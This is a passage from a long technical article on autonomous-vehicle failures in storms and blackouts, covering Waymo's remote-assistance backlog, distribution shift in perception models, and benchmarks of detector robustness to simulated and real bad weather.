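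The hotline should have been a second safeguard for that case. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the same surge in requests had also delayed its hotline responses, so the two safeguards failed together.

### The mobile network

Remote help also depends on a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Smith raised the same possibility but called it speculation. In its filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention a network failure. Lost connections may have contributed, but there appear to be no public measurements of the network that evening.

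Using several mobile providers may not solve the problem. According to Mission Local (2026), officials received preliminary reports of dropped or delayed emergency calls from customers of more than one provider during a separate network failure in San Francisco in March 2026.

Several companies told Markey's office that a car without a timely connection seeks a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The office objects that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without advice. Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system should arguably be classed as one that still relies on a human to take over.

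### Criticism and official inquiries

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US vehicle regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

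Waymo said it had not dealt with an outage on that scale before. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told the March hearing that it had not paused immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. Its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, called the delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable".

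Concern for riders is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but it does not explain why Waymo kept accepting new trips for almost an hour after requests surged. Koopman's advice would have been hard to follow perfectly, since a queue like the one in the example fills within minutes, but an earlier pause would still have left fewer cars to get off the streets.

Tesla's robotaxis kept running, according to Elon Musk, but they had human drivers on board and so offer no useful comparison.

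Regulators had trouble getting basic facts. At a state conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The only public explanation of the backlog comes from Waymo, which gave no request counts or waiting times that outsiders could check.

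San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size and joint exercises with city agencies. In response to the state's questions, Waymo said the outage raised no safety issue for the new rules to address. In May, the state commission's staff asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California.

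San Diego's transit agency had objected to that expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission set the objection aside in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees safe operation on the road. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a set of rules proposed in September, covers matters such as permits and airports and has no section on emergency plans.

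### What Waymo changed

Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, and that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company says it has also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

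Marking the region should help more than the alert, which only lets managers react sooner. Cars in a marked region would not send the requests that fill the queue, much as in the last row of the table. Waymo has published no test of either measure in a large blackout.

The drawback of the new instruction is that it removes a human check from thousands of crossings, which the whole fleet makes with the same software. Police often direct traffic by hand in a blackout, as they did in San Francisco. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued its November 2026 recalls partly because its cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. No public information links those recalls to the 2025 blackout, but a car that crosses without human confirmation needs to obey an officer directing traffic in the intersection.

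Failures with other shared causes need different remedies. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. Marking a blackout region would not have kept their batteries charged.

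## Distribution shift: conditions the training data did not cover

A perception system can fail in a storm even if no part breaks and remote staff answer every request, because its models were trained on data that contained few storms. Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the system receives in use. An input unlike those represented in the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

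A shift does not always cause a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, notes that no general rule links the size of a shift to the size of the danger. For example, a detector may work well in an unfamiliar city but miss people under umbrellas.

### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or the depth of a pool. Distribution shift means that

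P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*)

where P_train is the probability of that pair in the training data and P_use its probability in use. Either probability can be split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

In a storm, camera images are darker and full of streaks, so the distribution of input images, P(*x*), changes. An image of a pedestrian should still be labeled "pedestrian", so the distribution of labels for a given image, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

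A storm can also change how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that 1% of dark, shiny patches on the road are deep water on ordinary days and 30% are during a flood, but deep water looks the same in both cases. The flood has changed P(*y*) but not P(*x* | *y*). If an image is five times as likely to come from deep water as from something harmless, then by Bayes' rule the chance of deep water is about 5% on an ordinary day and 68% in the flood. A model trained only on ordinary days would still estimate about 5% during the flood.

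A change is hardest to notice when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome. At the creek crossing described earlier, the map and the waterline indicate the same shallow water before and after the current washes away the road, so a check for unusual images would not detect the change.

Real storms usually bring several of these changes at once. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the effect of new inputs from the effect of a changed relation:

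E₁[*ℓ*] − E₀[*ℓ*] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

Here *ℓ* is the model's error, E₀ is the average over the training conditions, and E₁ is the average over the conditions of use. *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are the corresponding average errors for a given kind of input.

Suppose a detector normally misses 5% of pedestrians in dry scenes and 20% in rainy ones, and a tenth of pedestrians appear in rain. It misses 6.5% overall. In a storm, four-fifths of pedestrians appear in rain and the detector misses 30% of them, so it misses 25% overall. If it still missed only 20% of pedestrians in rain, it would miss 17% overall. The larger share of pedestrians in rain therefore accounts for 10.5 percentage points of the increase, and the detector's worse performance in rain accounts for the other 8.

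Those 8 points may reflect a further change in the inputs rather than a change in the relation between image and answer, because "rainy" is a coarse label and the storm's rain may be heavier than the rain in the training images. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds that engineers can compare the two error rates only for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the training images contain no rain above 50 mm/h, there is no old error rate for rain at 100 mm/h.

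### Lost information and misread information

More training can correct a model's mistakes only if the sensor data contain the answer. When lightning saturates a band of pixels, the band is equally white whether or not a pedestrian stands behind it. If a pedestrian is there 2% of the time, the best any model can do from that band alone is to report 2%. For a yes-or-no question, the lowest error rate that any model can reach is

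E[min(P(yes | *x*), P(no | *x*))]

which is the average, over all inputs, of the probability of the less likely answer.

This limit depends on the system's inputs. If one camera image doesn't show the pedestrian, the previous frame or the lidar still may. Muddy floodwater is a harder case because it hides its depth from cameras, lidar and radar.

At other times the image shows the pedestrian clearly enough, but the model fails to recognise them. By the earlier estimate, 100 mm/h of rain in the air removes only about 22% of the contrast of a pedestrian 40 metres away. In daylight that should leave enough detail for a good detector, so if the model misses the pedestrian, the cause is probably its training. Water on the lens, however, can blur the image so badly that no amount of training would help.

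### Testing which one applies

When a network misses a pedestrian, engineers can start by lowering the confidence threshold. If a correctly placed box then appears around the pedestrian, the network had detected the person but scored the detection too low.

A stronger test is to retrain the model on the difficult condition and count the errors that disappear. Li, Klein and colleagues did this in *LAION-C* (2025) with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. They further trained a large image-recognition model, which had already learned from about two billion web images, on more than 336,000 distorted photographs. The model had to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs.

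| Distortion | Wrong before retraining | Wrong after retraining | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitches | 30.2% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Vertical lines | 48.8% | 6.4% | 87% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 11.8% | 2.2% | 81% |
| Geometric shapes | 35.6% | 10.2% | 71% |
| Mosaic | 54.8% | 19.4% | 65% |
| Stickers | 75.4% | 32.6% | 57% |

For every distortion, more than half of the errors were misreadings. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that the retrained model partly relied on unhelpful clues, such as the background, so it might do worse on photographs from elsewhere. The remaining errors may have occurred because the distortion destroyed the information or because the model needed more examples.

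*ACDC* (2021), the source of Mahin and colleagues' bad-weather photographs, has detailed labels for 4,006 images. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather image by itself and left blank any pixel they could not identify with certainty. They then used a clear-weather image of the same place and the original video to fill in what they could. The dataset marks the pixels whose labels changed as "invalid", meaning a person could not identify them from the bad-weather image alone.

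A model that gets valid pixels wrong is misreading them. Errors on invalid pixels are less conclusive, because a model can sometimes extract more from an image than a person can. In the *LAION-C* tests, the best models clearly beat the best of 19 human participants on three of the six distortions.

Engineers could combine these methods for storms by placing a pedestrian dummy at known positions and recording it in heavy rain with every sensor. They would then know where the dummy was even when no one could see it. They would retrain the detector on recordings from some storms and test it on others. If retraining reduced the misses, more storm data would be a good remedy. If the misses continued as the training data grew, and people could not find the dummy in the images either, the car would probably need a cleaner lens, another sensor or a lower speed.

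### The safety argument and its origin

Statisticians studied distribution shift long before it became a topic in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, listed it among five practical safety problems. According to the paper, a model in new conditions should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly.

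"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones but often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. The paper also warns that safety checks that rely on a learned model, such as checking that a robot's route is clear, can fail silently.

Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for distribution shift, gives each training image *x* a weight of P_use(*x*) / P_train(*x*), but it has limits. If storms make up one in 10,000 training images but one in ten images in use, each storm image gets a weight of about 1,000. In a set of 100,000 images, ten storm images would then carry about a tenth of the total weight. If the set contained no storm images, there would be nothing to weight. The correction also assumes that P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the image, has not changed,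 which nobody can check without correct labels for images from the storm itself.

The research fields have stayed close, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) surveys methods that each could borrow from the other. Applied to storms, the safety argument has four premises:

1. Extreme conditions are rare in the training data.
2. Ordinary test scores do not limit how often a model errs outside those data.
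3. A model can be confidently wrong there.
4. Many machines with the same model meet the same extreme together.

If all four premises are true, a fleet can build up an excellent record in ordinary weather, and then many of its cars can fail at once in a storm with no low score as a warning. That record is therefore not a good reason to expect the model to handle a storm well, though it may. The main objection is that larger and more varied training sets make the first three premises less true than they were in 2016.

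### How rare storms are in the data

Two public driving datasets contain little heavy rain. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) has about 194,000 training frames in roughly the proportions of everyday driving, and about 4% of them show rain of any kind. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of driving scenes with questions for testing AI models, 5.6% of scenes have light rain and 0.4% have low visibility. Heavy rain is not among its listed weather types, and all unlisted conditions together make up less than 3% of scenes.

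Researchers built *WOD-E2E* (2025), another Waymo dataset, by searching several million miles of driving for unusual situations and keeping about 0.03%. The largest groups involved intersections, debris and pedestrians, so floods can be only a small part of that 0.03%. Companies' private training sets may have a different mix of situations.

Even a rare condition can supply a lot of data if the dataset is large enough. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If one mile in 100,000 had been through floodwater (a hypothetical rate), the fleet would have recorded about 2,000 miles of flood driving.

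Web images add far more variety. Li, Klein and colleagues found that a large web dataset already contained pictures much like those in ImageNet-C, a standard test of blur, noise and simulated weather. The test therefore no longer presents anything new to models trained on web images, which weakens the first premise for cameras. The premise remains strong for lidar and radar, since few people post lidar recordings of floods online. Web photographs of flooded streets also rarely come with the water's depth.

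Developers can also simulate the missing conditions. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its vehicles have never encountered. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. The published examples include a tornado and a suburban street under standing floodwater with furniture floating in it.

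The announcement gives no measured improvement in safety. Even with realistic images of floods, a model can learn which water is too deep only if the simulator correctly links the water's appearance to its depth. Checking that link requires data from real floods. A Waymo drove into Salado Creek two months after the announcement, but this is weak evidence against the simulator because the car had detected the water.

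### The storms that fleets avoid

Withdrawing cars from a storm protects people, but it also reduces the storm data the fleet collects. Waymo paused service in Texas in May 2026 ahead of forecast severe weather, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reported, and later did the same in the Bay Area.

If a city had 20 hours of extreme rain in a year, a fleet of 800 cars that drove through all of it would record 16,000 car-hours of extreme rain. If the company paused service for 18 of those hours, the fleet would record 1,600.

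Those 1,600 hours would also be a biased sample. They would come mostly from storms that arrived suddenly or that forecasters underestimated, and would exclude the severe storms that forecasters predicted correctly. A model could therefore improve steadily on the data its fleet collected while learning little about the worst weather.

Pausing passenger service is still reasonable, because collecting data does not justify driving a passenger into a flood. During a pause, a company could have trained drivers record heavy rain on roads known to be safe, and use parked cars to record water on their sensors. Neither method would supply many examples of deep floodwater, so engineers would have to get those from closed test sites, fixed cameras or simulation.

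### What a good record establishes

The second premise follows from simple arithmetic. If *s* is the share of test cases that come from storms, the average error rate is

*e* = (1 − *s*) × *e*ₒ + *s* × *e*ₛ

where *e*ₒ is the error rate in ordinary weather and *e*ₛ the error rate in storms. Since *e*ₒ cannot be negative, *e*ₛ can be at most *e* / *s*. If the average error rate is 1% and storms supply 20% of the test cases, the storm error rate cannot exceed 5%. If storms supply only 0.1% of the cases, the formula gives a limit of 1,000%, which is no limit at all.

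Testing in storms solves this problem but takes many trials. Suppose a car handles *n* flooded roads without a failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well when *n* is above about 30.

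A run of 300 successes shows that the failure rate is below 1%. It would take 30,000 flooded roads without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A single failure among them would raise that upper limit on the rate by more than half.

The trials must also be independent and come from the right conditions. Driving through 30,000 harmless puddles doesn't show how a car will behave in a flood. If the 300 successes came from only three storms, the cars probably met similar water with the same software. If all the cars in a storm succeed or fail together, there are only three trials, and the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 63%. For the same reason, the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed during one blackout are weaker evidence than 7,000 crossings spread over many blackouts.

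Mallak and Maalouf (2026) show in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* how little an ordinary test can reveal. They trained models to steer a simulated car from camera images, using only recordings of rural roads on dry summer days. They then tested the models with up to three conditions changed, such as the season, the weather or the time of day. The table shows the share of test drives that three of the models completed.

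| Model | Training conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% |

A test in the training conditions could not have revealed the differences between these models. The results are also the best evidence here that broader training helps models handle unfamiliar conditions. The driving model became far more robust when its input was the output of BLIP-2, a model already trained on a vast collection of images and text. Two similar models, CLIP and DINO, helped almost as much.

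The results are still far from what a road vehicle needs. Averaged over all the changed conditions, the BLIP-2 version failed 11.5% of drives, each lasting less than seven seconds, or about one failure a minute. It also took 2.4 seconds to process an image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. The CLIP and DINO versions took less than a tenth of a second.

The BLIP-2 version fell below its average even in ordinary conditions, completing only 61% of drives on city streets on a dry summer day. Adding night-time recordings of rural roads to its training data raised this to 70%.

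The tests are also of limited use for storms because they included only moderate rain, which lowered success by about 7% on average. The effects of separate changes also did not simply add up. Moving from country to city lowered success by 31%, as did moving from day to night, but the two together lowered it by 29%. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. A storm changes the light, the road surface and the traffic at once, so estimates of its effect based on tests of each change alone may be badly wrong.

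Using training recordings from the right season helped more than adding recordings. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 percentage points from using 14 summer recordings instead of five spring ones. When both sets came from summer, the gain was only 4.8 points. A single autumn recording produced a better model than five spring ones.

Results from weather forecasting are more encouraging. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models forecast extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, better than physics-based models in every region they examined. Earlier studies had found that AI models did worse on record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues attribute many of those results to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts, and instead compared forecasts that give probabilities. *Can AI Forecast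 the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use beat the physics-based forecasts by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole.

These results show that learned models do not necessarily do badly in extremes. But heavy rain degrades the measurements that a car's perception system depends on, whereas thermometers still work in a heatwave.

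### Confident errors

The third premise is true of some detectors but not others. In a typical detector, the last layer converts a number *z* into a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), so a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of 4 gives 0.98. This formula does not measure how far an image is from the training data, so the reflection of a car's tail lights in a wet road may resemble a car closely enough to get a high score, even if the training data contained no such reflections.

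In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the average gap between confidence score and correctness grew from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN. DETR's gap grew from 0.44 to 0.55 in rain and 0.58 at night, while YOLO11m's shrank slightly in both conditions. Bad weather therefore does not always cause poor calibration, even in a detector that has never trained on it.

This measure does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, so it cannot prove overconfidence. Averaging over all boxes can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 boxes. Of these, 9,500 have scores near zero and are almost all wrong, so their scores are accurate. The other 500 have scores of 0.9, but only 70% of them are correct. The average gap is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, which looks excellent even though 30% of the high-scoring boxes are wrong.

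Developers can often recalibrate a detector, but that does not help it find more objects. Taylor and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in simulated fog, in which recalibration made the detector's confidence scores more reliable, but it still located objects less accurately than in clear air. They also discuss an experiment that tested a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and its errors were mainly missed objects.

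When a perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner receives the same output as it would for an empty road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described this kind of silent failure. Software that flags inputs unlike the training data may catch some of these cases.

### One storm, many cars

The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that the November flood in San Francisco stopped several Waymos in a single storm.

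Better training data make such failures less frequent but do not make them independent from car to car. If broader training cuts the share of floods that a fleet's model misreads from 10% to 1%, the remaining 1% can still trap every car that meets them. Giving half the fleet a different model would help only if the two models had different weaknesses, and models trained on data with the same few storms may well share weaknesses.

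## Measuring robustness with datasets and simulated weather

Researchers test how a detector handles storms missing from its training data by either adding artificial weather to clear recordings or collecting recordings in real bad weather. Artificial weather is inexpensive, and models that score higher on it tend to do better in real weather. However, training on it has brought only inconsistent gains in real rain, and the main benchmarks of both kinds leave out floods and lightning.

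### Average precision by hand

Suppose a set of test images contains five pedestrians. On a clear day a detector draws five boxes with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and all except the fourth contain a pedestrian. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, counting down from the highest score. It is 1 when the detector reaches the first, second and third pedestrians and 4/5 when it reaches the fourth. The fifth pedestrian has no box and counts as zero. Average precision is the mean over all five:

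AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0) / 5 = 0.76

In rain the detector draws only three boxes, and the second is wrong. Its average precision falls to (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.33, a relative loss of (0.76 − 0.33) / 0.76, or 56%. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls this percentage the relative corruption error. The details of the calculation vary between benchmarks, so their scores are rarely comparable.

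Average precision depends only on the order of the boxes when ranked by confidence score. If rain halved all five clear-day scores, average precision would still be 0.76. But a car that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would keep four correct boxes on the clear day and none in the rain. Taylor and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, meant to keep misses within 20%, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog.

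Other benchmarks test segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. The score for each class is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in at least one of them. Mean IoU is the average over all classes.

### From ImageNet-C to 3D benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. It contains ordinary photographs corrupted in 15 ways, each at five severities. Some corruptions add random noise to the pixels, and others blur the picture or compress it heavily. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness, and none of the 15 corruptions is rain. The frost effect lays a half-transparent picture of frost over the photograph.

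Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same corruptions to detection, including in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in good weather. They averaged the score *P* over every corruption *c* and severity *s*, and divided by the score on clean images:

mPC = (1/75) × Σ *P*(*c*, *s*)  and  rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

The detector Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 out of 100 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, or 33% of its clean score. The size of the pixel change poorly predicted the drop in score. Fog changes the whole image but leaves the outlines of objects intact, and it does far less damage than one kind of noise that changes few pixels.

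Later benchmarks also corrupt lidar data. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, corrupted versions of three driving datasets. The 27 corruptions include weather, sensor noise, missing data and misaligned sensors. The task is to draw a three-dimensional box around each object. The table shows nuScenes-C scores from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The scores are mean average precision out of 100, averaged over the five severity levels.

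| Model | Sensors | Clean | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 5.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| RoboFusion | Both | 69.9 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| RoboDistill (L) | Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

Most simulations of lidar in rain leave out water on the sensor's cover, so CenterPoint's small drop in performance in rain does not justify trusting lidar in a storm.

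The severity levels are also hard to interpret. On KITTI-C, a detector called LoGoNet scores 85.0 for cars in clean data. *RoboFusion* (2024) reports that it scores 57.3 at the lightest level of rain and 53.0 at the heaviest. The detector therefore loses about a third of its score at the lightest level and only another 4.3 points by the heaviest. Either the five levels are too similar or the detector is reacting to an artificial feature they all share. Users also choose a level from 1 to 5 rather than a rain rate, so they cannot compare a result directly with an ODD limit in millimetres per hour.

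Song and colleagues' RoboDistill model scores 86.8 for cars in KITTI-C rain and 88.1 in clean data. Without special pretraining, it scored only 56.8 in rain. But the pretraining used driving images with the same types of corruption as the benchmark. Michaelis and colleagues had told users not to train on their test corruptions, because they wanted to measure performance on unfamiliar ones. RoboDistill's result therefore shows that a model can learn to handle this simulated rain, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in any other kind of rain.

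### Real weather and small samples

Testing on real recordings removes the need to check whether the weather is realistic. ACDC contains camera images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Seeing Through Fog combines camera and lidar data, with about 12,000 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). RADIATE focuses on radar, and K-Radar has synchronised camera, lidar and radar data from rain, sleet, snow and fog.

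Datasets recorded in real bad weather are small compared with what a simulator can produce. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) lists 13,500 frames for Seeing Through Fog and 1.1 million for its own benchmark, which includes simulated corruptions. Foggy Driving, another real dataset, has 101 images. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on artificial fog raised a detector's score for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, measured on 33 real images.

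Small samples make results uncertain. If a detector misses 10 of 50 pedestrians in heavy rain, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Comparing two detectors on those 50 pedestrians would reveal only a very large difference.

Weather labels can also overstate the conditions in an image. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, and it scored 27.8 on clear images and 27.6 on rainy ones. They point out that many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road.

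### From artificial rain to real rain

A benchmark with artificial weather could still be useful if it ranked models in the right order. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on ACDC. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Based on the squares of these correlations, the artificial scores account for 58% of the differences between models in real weather overall, and 12% in fog.

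Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to collect such images. Their result for fog contradicts this, and they could not compare artificial with real rain because none of the 15 corruptions is rain. A correlation between scores also doesn't prove that the artificial weather is realistic. Michaelis and colleagues found that a stronger image-processing network raised detectors' scores about as much on most corrupted images as on clean ones. If better models score higher on all kinds of images, their scores on artificial and real weather will correlate even when the artificial effects don't resemble real weather.

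A remedy that works on artificial corruptions may not work outdoors. Michaelis and colleagues restyled their training photographs to look like random paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture, and trained it on both the originals and the restyled copies. Its score on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%. In real rain the score rose from 27.6 to 28.0, but the rain in those images was mild and had barely lowered the score, so there was almost nothing to regain.

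The night and snow images are a fairer test. Darkness had lowered the detector's score by 8.5 points, and the new training recovered 1.0 of them, or about an eighth. It recovered about a seventh of the loss in real snow and a fifth of the loss from artificial corruptions. The benefit did carry over to night and snow, but it was much smaller than the headline gain of 41% suggests.

In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated rain more realistic. Their program, CascadeRS, first estimates the distance of everything in a photograph and finds the road and pavement. It then mirrors the scene onto the wet ground, adds puddles and fog, and draws rain streaks in ten layers, with longer and brighter streaks close to the camera. When the researchers ran existing segmentation models on the resulting images, reflections caused a larger extra drop in scores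 than puddles.

The same models performed very differently depending on which older simulator generated the rain. One produced such extreme streaks that the models did far worse than in ACDC's real rain, but with two others they did almost as well as in clear weather. A developer could therefore make a model look fragile or robust by choosing the simulator.

Tijink and colleagues also trained models on mixtures with 9% artificial rain and tested them on ACDC's images of real rain. The table gives the results for one model, SegFormer-B2. The last column weights each class by how many pixels it covers, so the road counts far more than a bicycle.

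| Training images | Mean IoU | IoU weighted by pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 0.426 | 0.782 |
| With rain from an older simulator | 0.388 | 0.775 |
| With rain from CascadeRS | 0.427 | 0.806 |

The older simulator made the model worse. CascadeRS improved the weighted score but left the mean unchanged. In another experiment, with 30% artificial rain, the largest gains were for road and pavement, and the losses were mainly for rare classes such as buses and bicycles. A second model improved on both the weighted score and the mean. But none of the mixtures consistently improved an object detector, which matters more for avoiding collisions.

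One likely reason is that CascadeRS does not simulate drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC. Simulating them might help, but this has not yet been tested. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports consistent gains for two 3D detectors in real bad weather, but the detectors were trained on a mixture of simulated data and real recordings from such weather, so the gains cannot be attributed to simulation alone.

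Simulated rain in drone footage has the same problem. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) shows examples in which the rain streaks are equally strong at every distance and the shadows are sharp, even though clouds should be blocking the sun. Xia and colleagues argue that anyone who tests in simulated conditions should measure how much those conditions differ from real ones and check whether the difference changes the conclusion.

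### Confidence on the way to a stop sign

Average precision does not show whether a detection comes early enough. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recorded how detection confidence changes as a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator. Five detectors process each image, and any confidence score below 0.20 counts as zero. The system passes if the five scores average at least 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Three detectors can contribute at most 0.6 to the average, so at least four must detect the sign.

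The tests covered 972 combinations of weather and obstacles, then 1,056 harsher ones. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the system passed easily. Four of the difficult cases show how rain and obstruction combine.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
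| Rainy night, ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Heaviest rain, fog and low sun, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 19.5 m, then unstable until 8 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the second result to the rain and the ambulance together. Compared with the first row, though, the rain delayed recognition by only about 2 metres, and the ambulance alone was enough to make the system fail the test. In rain at night, confidence climbed to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car drew closer, and then rose past the threshold. A planner that had started to brake might have stopped braking when confidence fell.

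The test is too lenient in rain because it uses the stopping distance for a dry road. A car at this speed needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, according to the formula in the same study. A system that recognised the sign at 30 metres would pass, although the car could not stop in time.

Vassilev and colleagues also made two drives with a real car, in which a person stood in front of the sign. At 25 mph (40 km/h), all five detectors missed the sign until the car was too close to stop before reaching it. At 10 mph (16 km/h), average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. The drives support the finding that obstruction makes detection later and less stable, but they do not confirm the results for rain, because CARLA simplifies the weather and Vassilev and colleagues mention no rain on either drive.

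### Judging what each sensor can detect

ObsDriveBench, by Yan and colleagues, tests vision-language models with more than 13,000 questions based on about 1,300 K-Radar frames recorded in real weather. The models receive the lidar and radar data as overhead views. In the questions about sensors, they must judge whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all, and which sensor is most reliable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to these questions and to those on positions and driving decisions.

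| Model | What sensors can observe | Positions | All decisions | Choosing a cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 92.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 99.8 |
| ObsDrive-RL | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

Yan and colleagues trained the last of the four models for this benchmark. The other three had no such training, and newer general models may do better. All four did worst at judging what the sensors can observe.

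Yan and colleagues also conclude that bad weather clearly makes this judgement harder, but their figures are mixed. GPT-5 answered 39.6% of these questions correctly in normal weather, 39.1% in rain and 53.6% in sleet. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 56.2% in normal weather, 52.1% in rain and 57.4% in fog. Two other models have the same figures as each other in all five weather conditions but different results elsewhere, which looks like a copying error.

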